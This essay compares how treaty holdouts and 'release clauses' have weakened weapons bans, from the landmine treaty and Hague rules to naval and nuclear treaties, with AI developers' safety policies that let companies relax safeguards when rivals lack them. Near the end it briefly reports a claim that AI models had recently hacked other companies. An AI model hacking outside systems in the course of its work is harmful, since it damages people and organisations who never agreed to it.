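Ukraine is the landmine treaty member most harmed by mines and also one of the treaty's most serious violators. It suspended the treaty because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. It was in breach even before the war, having missed its 2010 deadline to destroy the mines it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Landmine Monitor found growing signs of Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025 but could not determine its extent. Ukraine still received a third of all international money for mine action in 2024.

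Lithuania first left a smaller treaty, the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode go on killing people much as mines do. More than 100 countries have joined the convention, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States never did. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and left in March 2025, the first country to withdraw, though it had no cluster munitions at the time. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never signed the convention. Opponents of Lithuania's decision warned that other bans would be next, and within two weeks of its exit the four defence ministers had made their recommendation on mines. The same war lay behind both decisions, so it is hard to say whether the first made the second easier.

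### Two readings of the landmine record

The landmine treaty can be seen as a success. For about 25 years, without the great powers as members, it led countries to destroy their stockpiles, nearly ended the export of mines and improved the behaviour of several holdouts. No member left during that time. Supporters of this view can add that the departures since then have not spread beyond Russia's neighbourhood, and that the five governments that left still feel obliged to explain themselves. Finland's government, for example, has said it would lay mines only in wartime.

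One can also argue that the ban lasted only while members gave up little by keeping it. European governments joined when they thought invasion unlikely, and Finland, with the longest border, did not join until 2012. Once the threat became real, the most exposed members left. On this reading, the years of compliance before then are weak evidence that the ban works, because a safety commitment is supposed to hold when someone is tempted to break it.

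The second reading explains the timing of the exits better than the first, but it predicts more exits than have happened. Norway borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Bangladesh is still a member although Myanmar, a holdout, has laid mines along their border. Lebanon joined in May 2026, when Israel, another holdout, had been fighting the armed group Hezbollah on Lebanese soil. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) stresses that the country joined during a crisis.

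These three countries probably differ from the rest in their military needs. Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the far north. Bangladesh does not expect Myanmar to invade, and Lebanon's army has never planned to stop Israel with minefields. None of them would gain much from the weapon it has given up. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states believe they would. A holdout seems to break up a ban like this one only when it threatens to invade and the banned weapon would help stop the invasion.

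Few holdouts meet both conditions. Thirty-five states are now outside the mine ban, counting the five that left. Some of the other 30 have used mines for decades, but so far only Russia has driven members to leave.

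## When do members release themselves because of an outsider?

A member that fears a holdout can withdraw from a commitment, as five countries did from the mine ban. Some commitments make this unnecessary with a *release clause*, which frees members from their duty if an outsider does what the commitment restricts. Governments like these clauses because none wants to be the only one still bound. But a badly written clause lets one outsider undo the whole commitment, even if that outsider has done nothing wrong.

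### The Hague rules

At conferences in The Hague in 1899 and 1907, governments agreed on rules for fighting on land. They promised, for example, not to use poison, kill soldiers who had surrendered or loot towns. The 1907 rules applied "only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention", a condition that lawyers call the *general participation clause*. If twenty countries were at war and only nineteen had joined the Convention, the rules bound none of them, even when members fought each other.

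The clause was sensible because without it, an army might have had to follow the rules against one enemy while that enemy's ally ignored them on the same battlefield. The condition was easy to meet in a war between two or three countries, but harder in a larger war, because any country that joined the fighting could cause it to fail.

The 1907 Hague convention applied only if every country in the war was a party to it. Serbia and Montenegro had signed but never ratified it, so when war broke out in August 1914 it strictly speaking bound nobody, and Germany, France, Britain and Russia were released from their promises to one another. This did less damage than it might have, because Serbia and Montenegro had both ratified the very similar rules of 1899. Governments also mostly accused each other of breaking the Hague rules and seldom claimed that the rules did not apply.

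A separate 1899 declaration banning shells that spread poison gas had a similar clause. In April 1915 Germany attacked at Ypres with chlorine from cylinders and argued that cylinders were not shells. Britain responded with gas that September. The United States had refused to sign the declaration, so its entry into the war in 1917 released any country still bound by it. This made no difference, since members had already been gassing each other for two years.

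At the Nuremberg trials, defence lawyers argued that the 1907 Hague convention did not apply because several of the countries at war had never joined it. The judges held that by 1939 all civilised nations accepted the Hague rules as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed a treaty. They therefore saw no need to decide whether the clause had released Germany.

Governments had already begun to drop the clause. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war stayed in force between members even if an outsider joined the war, but members owed nothing under it to the outsider's soldiers. The Soviet Union was an outsider, and German leaders used this to justify their treatment of Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died.

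The Soviet Union's absence from the 1929 Geneva Convention was an excuse for Germany's mistreatment of Soviet prisoners, not the cause. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to follow the Hague rules if Germany did, and Germany refused. When Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected that international law protected the prisoners anyway, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel replied that Germany was fighting to destroy an ideology. The Nuremberg judges agreed with Canaris about the law and sentenced Keitel to death.

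The Geneva Conventions of 1949 largely stopped members from releasing themselves because of an outsider. Members must follow the conventions with each other whatever outsiders do, and must also follow them towards an outsider that accepts and applies the same rules.

### A promise not to use gas first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations, which are statements that limit what a country accepts. These reservations turned the ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first. The countries considered themselves bound only towards other members, and no longer bound towards an enemy if it or its allies broke the ban.

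They were much narrower than the Hague clause. An outsider's presence in a war did not release members from their duties to each other. If one country used gas, its enemies could use gas against it in return, but they still could not use it against anyone else.

Two countries used gas on a large scale in the 1930s. Italy, a member, used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937. Neither country's use of gas led to a general return to it. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany assured each other that they would keep to the protocol, and their armies did not use gas against each other.

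The legal wording probably did not make the difference. Japan was Germany's ally, so Japan's gas attacks in China arguably freed Britain to use gas on Germany under Britain's own reservation. Britain never tried this argument. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them largely on military grounds. Both sides had large stocks and expected retaliation. The reservations kept retaliation legal, which an absolute ban would not have done, so in this case a release clause may have helped deter gas attacks.

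Reserving the right to retaliate with gas gave countries a reason to keep stocks of it. The later chemical weapons ban removed that reason by forbidding use under any circumstances, and France withdrew its reservation in 1996.

### Japan and the battleships

The London Naval Treaty of 1936 had the most carefully designed release clause of the period. Japan had walked out of the negotiations that January, and the United States, Britain and France signed without it, knowing that Japan might build whatever it liked.

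The treaty limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any country in the older Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had needed to order its guns earlier and had assumed that the limit would hold, so its five new ships had 14-inch guns.

The clause on size was less automatic. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons, but if an outsider ordered a larger one, a member could exceed the limit as far as it thought its security required. That member first had to tell the others what it planned and why. They then had three months to consult and try to keep the departure small.

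In February 1938 the three members asked Japan whether reports that it was building ships over the limit were true, and Japan would not say. The members invoked the clause at the end of March and agreed in June on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The United States then built four battleships of about that size, the *Iowa* class.

The members had only rumours and Japan's refusal to answer, but they were right. Japan had started work in November 1937 on the *Yamato*, which came to about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. The members had guessed too low. As intended, their clause let three countries respond to a fourth without abandoning limits among themselves. It could not restrain Japan, and it had no provision for restoring the old limit. Britain suspended the treaty when war came in 1939.

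### China and the treaties it never joined

Later arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had no clause about outsiders. They allowed a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and let that party decide which events qualified. This makes it harder to tell whether an outsider caused a treaty to end or merely provided a good justification for ending it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. China, which was not bound by the treaty, built such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it.

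The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was that Russia had tested and deployed a banned missile, which Russia denied. But President Trump had also named China when he announced the decision.

The timing fits the change in the American government better than it fits China's missiles or Russia's violation. John Bolton, who became national security adviser in 2018, had argued in 2011 that the treaty should either include China or end. China had been building these missiles for decades, and in 2007 the United States and Russia had responded by inviting other countries to join the treaty, without success. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in it.

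Later US actions suggest that China was more than a pretext. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put new missiles in Asia, and in 2024 the US Army took a launcher of a type the treaty had banned to the Philippines. But the treaty had always allowed the United States to counter China with missiles on ships and aircraft. Russia's breach gave the United States legal grounds to leave and the support of NATO allies, while China gave it much of its military motive, and either alone might not have been enough.

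New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China.

China's build-up was real. The American government estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 by 2025, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. American planners worry about having to deter Russia and China at the same time, and a new treaty might have fixed the number of American warheads for a decade or more.

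This objection is reasonable against a long treaty but weak against a short extension. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did too, and China could not have come close to 1,550 deployed warheads in that time. The United States had also set the demand aside in 2020. That June its negotiators put Chinese flags at empty seats in Vienna to shame China for staying away, but by October they were offering Russia a one-year extension without China.

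There were other obstacles. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine. Russia also wants future talks to cover British and French weapons, while China refuses to negotiate until the two largest arsenals are much smaller. If each side insists on including the other's partners, a two-country agreement becomes a five-country one. China was therefore a cause of the failure to negotiate a lasting replacement, but it was mostly a justification for letting even the temporary limits go.

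### What AI developers say they may do

Release clauses have since appeared in voluntary AI safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Eight of the companies set conditions for halting development. Four of the largest developers have also indicated, with varying clarity, that their precautions may depend on what rivals do.

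OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the most explicit. It rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and promises safeguards before it releases a High model and during the development of a Critical one. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
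- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

The framework itself adds a promise to share information that supports the claim of better protection. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had no such clause.

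On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was still pointing readers to the April 2025 version of its safety rules that day, though a rewrite was already under way, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

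OpenAI is not known to have used its release clause, and with Astra it tightened its safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed the change to early evidence of what Astra could do and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden for a developer whose rivals may not have it.

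Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The commitment allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless AI programme.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a much firmer commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

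In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's plans include keeping its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says of the more ambitious recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

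Under its policy, Anthropic now promises a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. That means, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or one that is part of an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make the same argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

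Competitors can also lead Anthropic to raise its standards. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, though this does not oblige it to pause.

Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In February 2025, the company added a statement to its safety framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave no criteria for deciding this and did not promise to announce its decision. By December 2025, the framework was at version 3.0, according to METR.

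Meta tied its policy to rivals in a less obvious way. In the version that METR quotes, Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that Meta cannot reduce. That level depends on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, Meta's would no longer be unique, so the threshold could move without Meta invoking an exception or telling anyone.

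None of the four is known to have lowered a particular safeguard because a particular rival lacked it. But in July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, found that all four had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

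### When a lone safeguard protects nobody

The best argument for a release clause is that some precautions are useless unless everyone takes them. If every attacker goes to the one careless company in the ten-developer example, the other nine could drop their safeguards against misuse and save money without harming anyone.

This argument works only if the careless company's model is as useful to attackers as everyone else's. If it is much less capable, attackers would prefer the better models, and safeguards on those still protect people. The argument also doesn't extend to accidents or loss of control where each developer's risk adds to the total. It would be consistent for a developer to relax its misuse filters after a rival's release but keep every precaution against losing control of its own systems. OpenAI could enforce this distinction through its third condition, that overall risk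 must not meaningfully increase, if it applied the condition honestly.

Anthropic relies more on a second argument, about influence. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

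Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has since called for the whole industry to slow down, explains how that influence works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that other companies then take more interest in those practices. He believes a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards.

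But he also concedes that a company that is not in the lead still has some influence, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic paused, it would therefore lose part of its influence but also take some of the pressure off its rivals. The company has not published an estimate of either effect, so the argument depends heavily on trusting the judgement of people who also have commercial reasons to stay ahead.

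### How one release excuses the next

The case against these clauses is that every developer can use them. In the ten-developer example, the total risk is 3.7% a year with nine members and one ordinary holdout. If one member then relaxes completely, the total rises to 5.5%, an increase of nearly half, which is hard to call insignificant. But when the last of the nine relaxes, it rises only from 16.8% to 18.3%, an increase of less than a tenth. Each release adds a similar amount of risk, but looks smaller than the one before because earlier releases have already raised the total.

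OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this slide but doesn't stop it, because a developer could keep the promise by being slightly more protective than the worst company in the industry. If every developer did that, one reckless outsider would set the standard for all of them, and the clause would create the weakest-link problem it was meant to address, even for risks that had been additive.

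Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected as soon as OpenAI published its clause. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is more sympathetic to Anthropic's 2024 version. He thinks the industry needs clear, public statements of how companies will react to one another, but objects that this one only relaxes commitments and does nothing to reduce harm. A clause could instead require more monitoring or a warning to governments when a rival behaves recklessly.

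The order of events is consistent with companies copying one another. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its sentence in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. But all three face the same competitors and might have reached the same conclusion independently.

A company that releases itself from a pledge also makes it harder for the next company to get anyone to rely on a similar one. One participant in the debate collected in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Anthropic was right to abandon its pledge but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise.

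### Who judges, and whether restraint returns

| Clause | What releases members | Who decides | What restraint remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague rules, 1907 | A country in the war has not joined | Automatic | None under the convention |
| Geneva Protocol reservations | An enemy or its ally breaks the ban | Each member | Full restraint towards other members |
| London Naval Treaty, 1936 | An outsider orders a ship over the limits | Each member, after notice and consultation | Whatever its security allows |
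| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Safeguards better than the rival's |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | No stated minimum |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Evidence is lacking that it leads or that all relevant rivals are careful | Anthropic | The company's own planned safeguards |

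Anthropic's current policy is closer to the Hague clause than to OpenAI's policy. Anthropic has a duty to match careful competitors only if *all* the relevant ones are careful, so a single reckless company releases it from that duty. The default when competitors' conduct is unknown has also changed. Under the 2024 version, restraint continued unless Anthropic found that another developer was being dangerous. Now the promise to delay begins only when Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

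In 1938 the naval powers questioned Japan directly before they released themselves, and they had to explain their plans to each other. No AI developer has promised to present its evidence to the rival it accuses, or to consult other members, before releasing itself. OpenAI would have to announce its decision, but Anthropic's list of competitor commitments includes no promise to announce when one of them starts or stops applying.

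Anthropic also changed its policy before the event it feared had happened, whereas the naval powers waited for reports of an actual ship. Anthropic acknowledges that no developer has yet paused while others continued without strong protections, but considers this likely enough to prepare for.

Companies find it hard to judge their own models, so judging a rival's would be difficult even with good intentions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two that would count toward its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private data, found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from that data.

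On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its promise to delay could therefore apply if it also has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that its closest rivals are careful. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still evaluating the implications. Outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because it withheld some of its forecasts to avoid helping competitors.

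Mengesha suggests having companies file their planned responses with a public authority in advance and forfeit money if they fail to act when their own conditions are met. That would make it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but someone would still have to establish what the rival had done.

It is also unclear whether members would resume restraint after releasing themselves. Anthropic's delay commitments would apply again if the evidence about its competitors improved. OpenAI's clause does not provide for restoring the old requirements if the reckless rival adds safeguards or withdraws its model. A rival cannot withdraw an open-weight model once it has released it.

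## Do holdouts make a rule less legitimate, or does the rule change the holdouts?

A developer that drops a safeguard because a rival lacks one treats safety as a bargain. But people also follow rules because they think they should. *Legitimacy* is the belief that a rule should be obeyed even if nobody would punish breaking it. It matters most where cheating is easy to hide, as under the biological weapons ban, which has no inspectors.

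A holdout can weaken that belief without doing anything dangerous. Members may feel exploited, as some volunteers in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment apparently did when they voted down arrangements that let one player keep everything. A refusal can also make a rule look optional. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban, it said it wanted the same position as the United States. The damage may be worse if members reward the outsider, as critics said the nuclear suppliers did when they exempted India.

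How much a holdout damages a rule's legitimacy depends largely on who it is. Few governments respect North Korea's moral judgment, so its rejection of the chemical weapons ban does little harm to the ban's reputation. India had campaigned for nuclear disarmament since the 1950s, so its refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave that treaty's other critics a respectable ally.

### How a rule reaches states that did not want it

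Holdouts also come under pressure to accept the rule. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how a new standard of behaviour, or norm, spreads. At first, campaigners and a few governments have to win over other states one at a time. Once enough have accepted the norm, many others follow with less persuasion because they want other governments' respect and don't want to stand out. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as most now do with women's right to vote.

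Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have accepted it. It also matters which states accept it, because some are *critical states*, whose absence would defeat the norm's purpose. About 60 countries, roughly a third of the total, supported a landmine ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which had produced mines, came to support it before the signing that December.

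If this account is right, holdouts do the most damage early, while a norm still lacks the support of critical states. Later, refusing mainly isolates them. But the one-third figure comes from only a few norms, and critical states are hard to identify in advance. The mine ban spread without the United States, Russia and China, all of which had made mines.

A widely accepted norm can also become customary law and bind outsiders, as the Hague rules did by 1939. A state can exempt itself as a *persistent objector* if it objects clearly while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. The usual example is a 1951 case between Britain and Norway over fishing waters. The International Court of Justice found that a proposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays had not become a general rule. It added that the limit would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

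A state can't exempt itself from a rule by staying silent or by objecting late. A holdout that wants to stay exempt must therefore keep defending its position in public, which becomes more awkward as fewer states agree with it. No state can exempt itself from the most basic rules, such as the bans on slavery and genocide, by objecting to them.

### The United States and privateering

A privateer was a private ship with a government licence to capture enemy merchant ships. In 1856, after the Crimean War, seven powers including Britain, France and Russia signed the Paris Declaration, which declared privateering abolished and protected most neutral trade in wartime. Dozens of other states joined, but they had to accept all of it or none.

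The United States liked the protection for neutral trade but refused to sign, because it had a small navy and expected to depend on privateers in a war. Secretary of State William Marcy argued that the ban on privateering favoured countries with large navies, whose warships could go on seizing merchant ships. He offered to sign if the declaration also stopped warships from taking private property. That would have deprived Britain of one of its main weapons, and the proposal was not adopted.

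Five years later the American Civil War reversed the government's interests. The Confederacy, which had almost no navy, licensed privateers, and the Union tried to join the declaration. Britain would agree only if joining had no effect on the war already under way, so the Union gave up. In 1863 Congress authorised President Abraham Lincoln to license privateers, but he never did. In 1898, at the start of its war with Spain, the United States announced that it would follow the declaration's rules. It still has not signed, but it has licensed no privateers since the War of 1812.

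Self-interest explains much of this change. By 1898 the United States had a modern navy, and converted merchant ships were little use against steel warships. But the declaration also helped change the holdout's behaviour by making privateering less profitable. Britain closed its ports to captured ships in 1861, so Confederate privateers had few places to sell what they took. The change took about 40 years, which would be a long time to wait if a holdout had a dangerous technology.

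### Unequal terms and the nuclear treaties

India objects that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a permanent privilege to the countries that tested nuclear weapons early. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by a little over two years. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by renouncing weapons that five other countries could keep. The five powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament had no deadline. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh later called the result "nuclear apartheid".

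Defenders of the treaty reply that a world with five nuclear powers is safer than one with fifty, even for countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons. Nearly every other state accepted the unequal terms, partly because its neighbours would accept them too.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, removed the inequality by forbidding the weapons to everyone. At the United Nations, 122 states voted for it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. By late 2025, 74 states had joined, more than a third of the world's countries, but none of the states that would have to disarm had done so.

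The nuclear powers have a serious case against the ban. The United States, Britain and France argued that it ignored the reasons countries rely on nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years. The treaty also leaves much of the verification of disarmament to an authority that members have yet to choose. Campaigners can put far more pressure on elected governments than on Russia, China or North Korea, so a ban that succeeded only in democracies could leave them exposed.

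Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban answer that the five recognised nuclear powers promised disarmament talks decades ago and are now modernising their arsenals. They also hope to stigmatise the weapons before their owners agree to give them up, as campaigners did with landmines. To keep the ban from becoming customary law, the five powers jointly declared in 2018 that they would not accept any claim that it contributed to such law.

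India also stayed away from the 2017 talks, saying that disarmament needed proper verification and belonged in the Conference on Disarmament. Those are reasonable objections, but they show that inequality was not the only thing keeping India out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cuba also called that treaty discriminatory and stayed out until 2002, but it never built a bomb.

Staying out looks more justified when the objector had no say in the terms, or when the privileged members have broken their commitments. India's complaint about the slow pace of disarmament is fair, but its complaint about exclusion is weaker because it took part in the negotiations of the 1960s. An objector is also more convincing if it respects the rule's purpose without joining, as Cuba did. But even a justified refusal can be dangerous. Pakistan had the same reason to fear India's bomb whether or not the treaty had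 treated India fairly.

### Does the public care how many others join?

Survey experiments test more directly whether holdouts make people less willing to support a rule. In 2012 the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve surveyed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, publishing the results in 2013. Each person saw four pairs of invented climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied features including the cost, the number of countries taking part and the penalties for missing targets.

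Bechtel and Scheve (2012), in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, an early version of the study, report that people were 9 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement with 80 countries, and 15 points more likely to choose one with 160, than one with 20. The 15-point gain exceeded the 10-point drop in support when the cost doubled from 0.5% to 1% of national income. Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a Stanford press release, gives 15 points for the step from 20 to 80 countries, but the early version gives that figure for 160.

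People may want more countries in an agreement because it will work better or because it seems fairer, and the study found signs of both. Having 160 countries instead of 20 added 20 points among people who strongly supported climate cooperation in general, but only 9 among those who didn't. Respondents also played a game in which they could share a gift card with another winner. Those whose generosity depended on the other person's were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement.

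In the survey, going from 80 to 160 countries added only 6 points to public support, so each extra country mattered about half as much as in the step from 20 to 80. At that rate, three or four missing countries would hardly change support. Raising the members' share of world emissions from 40% to 80% also increased support, though less strongly. But the survey didn't name the countries, and people might react much more strongly if they knew that China or the United States was missing. Other features of an agreement matter too. Jordan reports that design changes raised American support from 29% to 47%.

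A later experiment bears more directly on important holdouts. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Approval was 53% if their own country acted alone and 59% if other major economies adopted one too. The difference almost vanished among people told that the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change. Among those told that it would prevent most of them, approval was still higher if other economies took part, at 62% compared with 57%.

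The absence of every other major economy reduced support by six points, which is enough to lose a close vote but far from a collapse. Respondents also preferred lower climate costs in other countries as well as in their own. This fits poorly with the idea that people mainly fear exploitation, because someone worried about carrying an unfair share should want others to pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may expect high spending abroad to put pressure on their own country, or may not want foreigners to suffer.

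The evidence on AI is thinner. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Americans became significantly more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. A holdout might therefore erode public support for a ban on an AI weapon faster than support for a climate treaty, because people would fear attack as well as unfairness. But these results are a poor guide to how people would react if one company refused to test its chatbot.

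### China's objection to the slowdown call

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down and for the United States to seek an agreement with China. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The foreign ministry said more generally that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance.

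The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei admits a slowdown will need China's cooperation, yet is trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

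One reply is that rivals can restrict each other's access to technology and still negotiate. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear tests and missiles. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this while still supporting chip restrictions. But the most successful Cold War treaties required both sides to give something up. An AI agreement that preserved an American lead would meet the same objection that Pakistan makes to a ban on producing fissile material.

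Amodei defends the restrictions mainly by arguing that a Chinese lead would be worse. He says Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger without showing how a lead in AI models would become military domination. He adds that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

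China has outlined an alternative. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called in a speech for a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). So China objects more to the terms on offer than to the idea of common rules. The phrase doesn't show what limits China would accept on its own developers if the chip restrictions ended. The American government wasn't offering to slow down either. President Trump dismissed the idea and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

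### Zuckerberg and concentrated power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already made a different objection in August. *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay he signed, argues that the main danger is a few companies, governments or AI systems controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He writes that people disagree about what matters, so no single system can be good to everyone. He wants to distribute the technology widely so that people and institutions can keep one another in check.

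He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about computer security, where everyone could use AI to repair their systems. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

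This is a strong objection to any commitment that leaves the best models with a few companies that nobody checks. It is weaker against safety testing, which doesn't by itself limit how many companies may build AI, although small companies may struggle to afford it. Zuckerberg himself proposes giving the government early access to models in training and letting Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases.

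The lawyer example also works because lawyers oppose one another directly, whereas a second person able to make a dangerous virus does not cancel out the first. Zuckerberg accepts that biological misuse may need a different answer. He favours tighter control of physical materials, faster development of cures, and a change of strategy if harmful cases begin to appear, though by then the model may already be on thousands of computers.

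Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubted that Meta or anyone else could control such systems, and noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report both replies in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

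Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which a ruling family splits, each side keeps some of the dragons, and the two sides go to war. A balance of power can keep the peace, but it can also give both sides the means to fight. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Zuckerberg's objection to concentrated power also depends partly on who would hold it. He wants superintelligence for everyone, yet he supports export controls that slow foreign developers and warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

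### Who is entitled to set the pace?

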